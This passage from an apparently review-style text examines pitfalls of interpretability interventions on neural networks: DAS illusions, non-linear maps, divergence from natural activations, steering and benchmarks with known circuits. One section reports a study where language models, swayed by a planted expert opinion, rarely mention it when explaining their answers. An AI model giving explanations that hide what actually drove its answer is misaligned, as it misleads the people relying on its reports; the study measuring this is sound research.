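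The MLP layers of GPT-2 small have 3,072 neurons each but write to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of a layer's activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for whether the indirect object is the first or the second name in the sentence, then patched along that direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name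 on average, as expected if the patch reversed the variable.

| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three Name Mover Heads do not use it to compute their attention. The MLP direction depends mostly on activity that cannot reach the output, and copying the whole layer does not reproduce the effect of copying a small part of it. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It is also close to the direction that the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

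Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the layer takes part in the computation. The layer reads from the residual stream, so some direction in its activations will correlate with the variable. It also writes to the stream, so some direction can produce the intended change there. DAS only has to add these two directions together. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect.

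The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of it, as described in the previous section. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction in the MLP. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

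### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects h₃. The output weights in the example are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ that points in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The argument does not quite work, because patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1 and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. However, v also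 passes the rescaled test, which is a problem for Makelov and colleagues. The network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part from any direction that affects the output leaves the same direction.

No patch of this kind can distinguish h₃ from v in the example. If x is 5 and we reset v to its value for x = 1, the state becomes (3, −2, 5) and y falls to 1. By the usual standards, v is both sufficient and necessary. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that with a different choice of axes, v would look like the direction the network uses. The matching condition also depends on the axes. The patched state (3, 2, 1) contains a value that never normally occurs if we measure each neuron separately, but if we measure along v and two directions at right angles to it, every value is ordinary and only the combination is new. Preferring h₃ requires the reasonable but extra assumption that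 the neurons are the network's real parts.

One result in GPT-2 does not depend on the choice of axes. Copying the MLP's whole activation is the same intervention however one divides it into directions, and it did not move the model towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the layer contains two real signals about the order of the names that cancel each other out, partly because random weights give the same result and partly because the cancellation would have to happen in every such layer. Even if it did, the layer as a whole would not be passing the order of the names on to the Name Mover Heads. Makelov and colleagues therefore have the better case on how the model ordinarily chooses a name, and a report that this MLP direction carries the variable would mislead anyone asking that question.

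Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the experiments. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and note that their work on Alpaca reached accuracies of around 85%. The logit measure can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's answer stays the same. However, Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

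In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that the search could then just fit that pair. They also object that the hypothesis implied by the search, "return the source's answer", is true of any model that returns answers.

So a researcher who followed Wu and colleagues' standards would not have been fooled by this MLP layer. But high accuracy does not always protect against this mistake, since v scores perfectly in the small example. (A later section reports how often DAS uses inactive routes that researchers have planted.) Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components cannot bypass the intervention at that position, and confirming what a direction does by other means. Both groups found that the order of the names is readily available in the residual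 stream after layer 8.

### When the map can be any shape

DAS only considers rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

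- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Since each input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and assign it whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map has to turn a new combination of those values back into activations. It can use activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, because the third condition guarantees that some exist. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network's activations only have to distinguish its inputs. Sutter and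 colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so the paper also tests whether training can find one. It replaces the rotation in DAS with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network. On the matching task, rotations found the variables easily in the first layer and poorly in the third, as in the original experiments. The reversible maps did almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the network computes the variables. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even in untrained networks.

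They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised variable was which of the two names the sentence repeats. With a flexible map, the accuracy was 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, although it was sometimes higher.

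The flexible map did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that much of its success was specific to the names it had seen. An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this problem, because most of Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on.

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this to an older philosophical debate. According to early theories, a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes the system's states to the program's states in the right order. Critics replied that almost anything runs almost any program by this standard, and many philosophers concluded that the mapping must meet stricter conditions. One such condition is that the system must respond to interventions in the right way, but the theorem shows that this is not enough.

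### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can fit the same network even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

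The researchers first looked for circuits by deleting every possible selection of neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. This step is ambiguous because a gate has only two values, while a neuron can have many. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

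Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes alignments that contained a redundant variant of another.

Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

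The circuit test measures only sufficiency, and a network with spare capacity has many parts that could each compute the answer alone. Finding 85 such circuits in the XOR network therefore does not show that it computes its answer in 85 ways. In an undisturbed run, the same neurons are active and pass the same values to later neurons under every interpretation. The counts cast more doubt on claims about which algorithm the network uses. A researcher who found one of the 159 alignments and stopped there would have a perfect score and no reason to suspect that a different algorithm had one too.

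### Restricting the maps, or the claims

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest this when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the variable along straight directions. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Rotations intuitively seem better to them, because the scores from rotations followed the models' performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also cite evidence that networks store some concepts in ways other than along straight directions. Allowing only simple maps also would not exclude the MLP direction in GPT-2, because researchers found it with a rotation, which is a simple map.

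Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by choosing the smallest, either. They ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. They think stricter requirements might help, such as accounting for every state of the network and giving causal grounds for whatever an explanation leaves out.

Another response is to give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this defensible, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adopts it. This standard makes sense for control, since someone who wants to change the output of the three-neuron network can use either v or h₃. It is not enough for claims about why a model produced an output, because those claims concern what happened before anyone intervened.

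*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found statistically significant responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper recommends also running each interpretability method on networks with random weights, which it considers a minimal check. It also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. If the data are too weak to distinguish them, restricting the kinds of explanation helps. If the network has several ways of computing the same answer, researchers need more targeted interventions.

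### Matched null interventions

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control for the intervention itself. Alongside the direction for a variable, the researcher builds a second direction by the same procedure but without the variable's identity, and intervenes on both. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the variable's direction − effect of the null direction

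His test case is whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. He gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had favoured a particular wrong option. With this sentence, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When he asked them why they had chosen it, they rarely mentioned the expert (in 6.4% of cases for one model and under 2% for the other two). The expert's opinion might still have influenced the explanation without appearing in it.

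To find out, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the model's activations that predict which option the expert had named. These directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance on new questions. He then removed the activity along them, or replaced it with the activity for a different named option, and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation. As nulls, he used a random direction that matched the overall spread of the activations and a direction fitted by the same procedure with the option labels shuffled.

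In Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest effect, the direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. Comparing the cue's direction only with the random direction would have made the result look like a success, because the cue's direction clearly outperformed the random one.

Several other rules limit the researcher's freedom to search. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the cue could be predicted there, and fixed it before looking at any intervention's effect. Choosing the layer where an intervention works best and then reporting that it works there would be circular. He also fixed the criteria for success in advance and analysed the test questions once. He recorded how much each intervention changed the activations, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very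 different sizes.

None of the three models met the criteria. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met them on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh reports two caveats. The edits along its cue direction and its null direction differed in size, and the experiment simultaneously changed which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. When a control fails, he calls the influence "not established", because the cue could act through a direction or component that nobody tested.

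These directions were trained to predict the cue, whereas DAS trains its directions to change the output, so its search is more likely to find an effect. A random direction is therefore an even weaker control for DAS. A fair control would repeat the whole search with shuffled targets or in a network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights amounts to the random-network control. The random weights did at least as well as the trained ones, so the MLP direction in GPT-2 would have failed this control.

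A matched null tests whether an effect depends on the variable, not whether the network ordinarily produces the effect that way. In the three-neuron network, patching v always sets the output to the source's value of x. Shuffling the values of x would destroy that relationship, so v would pass the test even though it relies on a dormant neuron. Detecting that reliance requires comparing h₂ in the patched run, where it is 2, with h₂ in ordinary runs, where it is always 0.

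## How far interventions take a network from its natural activity

With only three neurons, we can easily see that patching v gives h₂ a value it never ordinarily has. A layer of a language model has thousands of entries, so researchers need a way to measure how far an intervention moves the whole layer from its natural distribution. Grant and colleagues call this departure "divergence". They measured it for three common methods and asked when it undermines a claim about how the network ordinarily works.

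### Ordinary values in new combinations

Suppose that the values of two neurons on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. One input gives the state (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If a researcher copies the second neuron's value from (0, r) into (r, 0), the patched state is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = √2 r

or about 1.41 times the radius. This state is well outside the disc, although each neuron has a value that it takes on some ordinary input.

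If a network's natural activity lies within a ball of radius r, a patch that combines two inputs can reach at most √2 times that radius from the center, in any number of dimensions, because the two inputs contribute perpendicular parts, each of length at most r. Mixing activity from k inputs, as causal scrubbing can, may reach √k times the radius.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual entries between states in a set always produces another state in the set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its entries take separately. The condition is necessary because swaps can build any such combination one entry at a time, starting from a state with the right first entry, then copying the second entry from a state that has it, and so on. If no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it. If the set is also convex (it contains the line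 segment between any two of its points), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

A network's components depend on one another, so its natural activity is unlikely to fill such a box. In the network where A₁ and A₂ both equal x, only three of the nine combinations of their values occur. The theorem shows that some patch leaves the set of natural states, but not how often patches do so. When pairs of inputs are chosen at random, patched states have the same distribution as natural ones only if the copied part is statistically independent of the rest.

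### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues' main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another. In the toy network, where y = A + B + 10D, A is ordinarily 2, 3 or 4. Doubling it gives 4, 6 and 8, and the shortest way to match the two sets moves the points by 2, 3 and 4, an average of 3. Zero ablation also gives a distance of 3, and mean ablation gives 0.67. Since two samples of natural activity also differ somewhat, Grant and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the distance between natural activations and the natural activations that the intervention was meant to imitate.

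They tested these methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average activations under two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts, at every layer.
- Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation using a few active features. They compared 2,000 of these reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with the originals.
- Boundless DAS swaps learned directions between inputs. They examined 1,000 intervened vectors from the language model Alpaca.

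All three methods moved activity further from the natural distribution than the baseline did. Grant and colleagues also used other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. For mean-difference patching, they plotted the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance, but noted that this measure did not always match how divergent the activity looked in a plot.

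*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations. It used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For a model with eight billion, the figures were 6.91 and 2.60.

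Some researchers now check how far their own interventions move activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in the model Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and concludes that they stayed well within the natural range. But 90% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity between 0.997 and 1. A similarity of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, compared with 4.4 degrees for 0.997, so this check alone allows changes larger than most natural differences. The paper's better argument is that interventions moved activations about equally far at several token positions but had the expected effect at only one. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though the effect could still come from a hidden pathway that starts at that position.

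### Divergence that makes no difference

A layer reads an activation vector h through a matrix of weights W. The null-space of W is the set of changes that the matrix turns into zero:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh, so adding v to h doesn't change what the next layer computes. For example, if the rows of W are (1, −1) and (2, −2), adding (1, 1) to h has no effect. Grant and colleagues regard this kind of divergence as harmless to claims about the output. The same is true of changes that keep a ReLU's input negative, since the ReLU still outputs zero. In the toy network, B = ReLU(2 − A) is 0 whether 2 − A is −1 or −2.

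Divergence can also be harmless when later components use only part of the information in a value. Suppose one component equals 2, 3 or 4, a second equals plus or minus the first, and the network uses only the sign of the second. Copying −4 into the second component when the first is 2 creates a combination that never ordinarily occurs, but the output is the same as it would be with −2.

### Divergence that misleads

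Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment does not reveal. In their worked example, a vector of four numbers feeds three ReLU units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network sums its units to get a score and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero (the original uses different names for the outputs). Two ordinary inputs produce "yes" and two produce "no". The average "yes" state minus the average "no" state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a "no" state should produce "yes".

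| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes-2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No-1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-1 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No-2 + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds with both No-1 and No-2. With No-2, it works through unit 1, which also produces "yes" in ordinary operation. With No-1, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

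Grant and colleagues then move the intervened No-1 state to the nearest weighted average of the two "yes" states. The answer returns to "no", which they take to confirm that unnatural activity had produced the "yes". But this procedure also reverses the effect of the successful intervention on unit 1. Both intervened states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two "yes" states, where the score is 0. Losing an effect after this kind of projection is therefore weak evidence that the effect came from a hidden pathway.

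An intervention can have an effect that goes unnoticed. Suppose the network in the example can also give a third answer, whose score is unit 3 + c − 1, where c depends on the context. After the intervention on No-1, the other two answers each score 0.25. If c is 0, the third answer scores −0.5 and loses, so the effect is not visible in the network's answer. If c is 0.9, the third answer scores 0.4 and wins, although it would have scored −0.1 without the intervention. To rule out such changes, researchers would have to test every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend testing a range of contexts and reporting any units that become active only under the intervention.

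### Whether the harm can be detected

Grant and colleagues also propose a test for harmless divergence. Researchers fit a flat surface to the natural activations nearest to the intervened state, then add the part of the state that lies off the surface to many natural activations. If this barely changes the output for any of them, the divergence counts as harmless. In the example above, the off-surface part is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for No-1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for No-2. Adding either to Yes-1 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5. The test therefore classifies both as harmful, although only one of the two successes depended on unit 3.

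*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, uses a simpler rule. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (the distance in standard deviations, accounting for correlations between entries) from the mean of natural activations is above 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise.

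This rule can go wrong in both directions in the toy network. A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.82 on ordinary inputs, so values of 1 and 5 are both about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. Setting A to 5 when x is 4 raises y from 4 to 5 without activating B or D. This would count as pernicious under the rule because the effect is large. Setting A to 1 when x is 2 activates B, which keeps y at 2. This would count as harmless, although B has hidden A's contribution. The threshold is also better suited to single numbers than to long vectors, because if vectors with 768 entries follow a normal distribution, a typical one has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28.

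A large divergence from natural activity can be harmless and a small one can cross a threshold, so measuring divergence more precisely would not solve the problem. In tests described in the next section, Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activity at the point of intervention did not reliably identify which successful interventions used a planted pathway.

### Why the harm depends on the claim

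Slides by Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found "a computational pathway that does X" from claiming to have found "the computational pathway that does X". Unit 3 is evidence that the network has a pathway to "yes", but it doesn't show how the network ordinarily reaches that answer, because the network doesn't use unit 3 on any ordinary input.

Even a change in a weight matrix's null space can matter for some claims. If the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), adding (1, 1) to its input changes each product of a weight and an input entry, but the changes cancel in the sums. The change doesn't affect claims about the layer's output, but it may affect a claim about one of those products.

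Grant and colleagues conclude that any divergence outside the null-space is potentially pernicious. This is a reasonable warning, but a rule against all such divergence would exclude harmless experiments such as setting A to 5.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence during DAS. For each swap, they worked out which values the hypothesised variables should have afterwards. They then averaged the natural activations from inputs on which the variables have those values. This average is the counterfactual latent vector, and the new loss penalises departures from it:

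L = Σ (½‖ẑ − z\*‖² − ½ cos(ẑ, z\*))

Here ẑ is the part of the intervened vector that carries one variable, z\* is the same part of the counterfactual latent vector, and the sum runs over the variables. The cosine is 1 when the two parts point the same way. Researchers can add this loss to the usual DAS loss, with a weight they choose.

In an artificial task with ten classes and two relevant features, the usual loss gave an earth mover's distance of 0.043 along those features and an accuracy of 98.1%. The new loss reduced the distance by almost half, to 0.024, and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 97.7%. The directions learned with it also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 trained alignments, however, a 0.01 reduction in the distance was associated with an accuracy only 0.3 percentage points higher. The slides by Grant and colleagues show that the loss also reduces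 divergence in a language model that judges prices.

The loss does not specifically target pernicious divergence. It also requires a hypothesis that specifies the variables' values on every input. Averaging can produce an unnatural target, such as the midpoint between Yes-1 and Yes-2. Grant and colleagues say they tested only a narrow set of simple settings and have no reliable way to identify pernicious cases.

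Restricting the loss to the directions that carry the variables also prevents it from distinguishing v from h₃ in the three-neuron network with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Copying v from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives the state (3, 2, 1), which matches the ordinary state for 5, (5, 0, 5), along v because the patch copied that value. The loss is therefore at its minimum for v, as it is for h₃. An earlier version of the loss compared whole vectors and would favour h₃, because the squared distance from the ordinary state is 16 after patching h₃ and 24 after patching v.

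### Amplified activity

Many experiments deliberately exaggerate a component's activity. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations, or multiply the activity of a feature, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Doubling A in the toy network shows the risk:

| x | A after doubling | B | D | y | y if only A contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
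| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 38 | 8 |

The result is as expected when x is 2, because 4 is an ordinary value of A. For the other inputs, most of the output comes from D, which is inactive in every ordinary run. A researcher who measured only y would be right that raising A raises the output, but would greatly overestimate the size of the effect.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a second, more interpretable model trained to imitate Haiku's MLPs. According to Grant and colleagues, some of the paper's experiments multiplied feature values by up to 15. Others inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, although such features are ordinarily zero or positive.

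Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its features suggested that it first works out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps where the replacement was not a US state needed stronger activation. The researchers suggest that these replacement features may "fit" less naturally into the mechanism. That is plausible, but the need for stronger activation is also a reason for caution, because the stronger an intervention has to be, the more likely it is to work through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

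The effects were also specific, which general damage would not explain. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but left features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues had grouped and labelled the features before they measured any effects. But their procedure holds activity fixed before a chosen layer, which guaranteed some of the agreement between prediction and experiment, so they relied mostly on changes in the model's output.

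Steering gives stronger evidence when it works only where the steered features are ordinarily active. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet with the word "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for that word were already active at the end of the previous line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word only when done at that position. If steering had worked equally well at positions where the features are ordinarily inactive, it would have shown only that the features can influence the final word.

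Successful steering shows that a component can produce a behaviour, but does not show that it ordinarily does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation. They prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. There are only countably many possible prompts, so their activations occupy countably many points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has probability zero of landing exactly on one. This also holds for steering vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

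Exact matching is a strict standard, however. A random change in the twentieth decimal place would also fail it, without making any practical difference to later components. The theorem therefore does not establish how far steered activations lie from natural ones. More relevantly, Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three language models and found no close match, although a search cannot cover all prompts. They warn against concluding from successful steering that a user could cause the same behaviour with text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats departure from natural activity as a matter of degree, and assumes that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably as steering moves it further away.

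### Moving activations back

Luo and colleagues tried to correct steered activations using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations from web text. After steering an activation, they mixed it with an equal proportion of random noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides unusual details, and the diffusion model replaces them with typical ones while keeping much of the intended change.

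For steering effects of the same strength, this made the text more fluent, both in tests on 500 autoencoder features and when steering a model towards particular character traits. Some of the damage from steering therefore seems to come from unnatural activity rather than the intended change.

More fluent text does not show that the model used its ordinary mechanism to produce it. The diffusion model handles one token and one layer at a time, so it cannot detect unnatural combinations across tokens or layers. It also learned what is typical of web text in general, not of the inputs that define a particular behaviour.

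Projection can also weaken the experiment. If doubling A gives 6 and a projection moves it back to the nearest ordinary value, 4, then y is 4 instead of 16. D is no longer active, but the experiment now tests only the effect of setting A to 4, which the researcher could have done directly.

### Whether mild interventions can separate rival explanations

An experiment on a small network suggests that interventions close to natural activity can sometimes tell competing explanations apart. Two rival subcircuits reproduced the full network's behaviour equally well, even with noisy and unusual inputs. When the experimenters set shared neurons to values in their normal range, one subcircuit matched the full network's response slightly better than the other.

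More extreme values did not help. Applying them to shared neurons let most subcircuits pass, probably because the network's tanh units saturate and give nearly the same output for all very large inputs. Applying them to neurons outside the subcircuits made every subcircuit fail, while normal values had little effect. These failures show that the excluded neurons can affect the output at extreme values, but they are not evidence that those neurons contribute without intervention.

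The size of an intervention matters less in software than in biology, because there is no measurement noise to overcome. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ both equal x and researchers want to know which one the output y copies. They cannot find out by observation, but they can by raising A₁ by 0.01. The output rises by 0.01 if it copies A₁ and stays the same if it copies A₂.

Mild interventions cannot distinguish between explanations that differ only outside the natural range. For example, "y = A" and "y = A + B + 10D" make the same predictions for every value of A between 2 and 5. This does not weaken claims about ordinary computation, but researchers who want to predict the effects of stronger interventions have to test some.

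A very small change can activate a hidden pathway if the pathway's threshold lies at the edge of natural activity. In the network where y = A₂ + ReLU(A₁ − A₂), raising A₁ by 0.01 activates it, and y rises as if it were a copy of A₁.

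## Tests in systems whose mechanism is known

We can check every method against the arithmetic in the toy network, but we have no independent description of a trained language model's mechanism, so when an intervention produces the expected answer, we can't check whether the model used its ordinary mechanism or a hidden pathway. Researchers therefore also test their methods on systems that people designed and on models they have altered in a known way.

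### A microprocessor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level, down to its 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

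| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude from the second row that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The experiment did not reveal the chip's adders or registers, or the cycle in which it reads and carries out each instruction. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because each game mixes many.

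The counts do not separate working transistors from idle ones either. Forcing a transistor on is like fixing a network component at a constant value. If the transistor is normally on throughout start-up, forcing it on changes nothing, even if the game depends on it. If it is normally off, forcing it on may stop the game by disturbing other parts of the chip.

Recording without intervening was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they knew from the chip's design that none of them was directly related to pixel brightness.

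### Transformers with a known circuit

A microprocessor differs from a neural network in many ways, so researchers have also built transformers with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One of its programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The model also has an attention block before these two components and an MLP after them, which do nothing but are required by the transformer layout. A good method should select the two working components and reject the other two.

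Even a compiled model can contain components that no input uses. The compiler lists the values that each variable might take and builds lookup tables for them, but Lindner and colleagues note that the list sometimes includes values that never occur. An intervention that sets a variable to one of those values could activate a table entry that no input activates.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. They lack the normalisation step that can partly hide the effect of removing a head, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a method works despite this masking.

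Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to contain a known circuit. During training, they swapped the values of the circuit's components between inputs and penalised the network when its output differed from what the circuit predicted. With this penalty alone, some components outside the circuit still affected the output. They fixed this by adding a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped an outside component's value.

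Gupta and colleagues' check with other kinds of ablation shows that even a "known" circuit depends on how circuits are defined. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation, components outside it did too. The researchers suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. Another possible explanation is that the second penalty pushes outside components towards constant values rather than zero, so a later component can come to depend on one of those constants, as with the neuron that always outputs 5. The component that supplies the constant is then part of the ordinary computation, even though the circuit used as the right answer leaves it out.

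On these models, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to decide which to keep, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. Earlier comparisons, mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear winner. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues continued training until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. This may partly explain the new result, since small gradients would put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage.

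### Faithful circuits and true circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison between finding a faithful circuit and finding the true one. Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on four language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks the network's components or connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues built circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking and gave everything else its value from a paired input. They calculated faithfulness with the same formula as Rai and colleagues, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

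They compute two scores from these results:

- CPR is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better.
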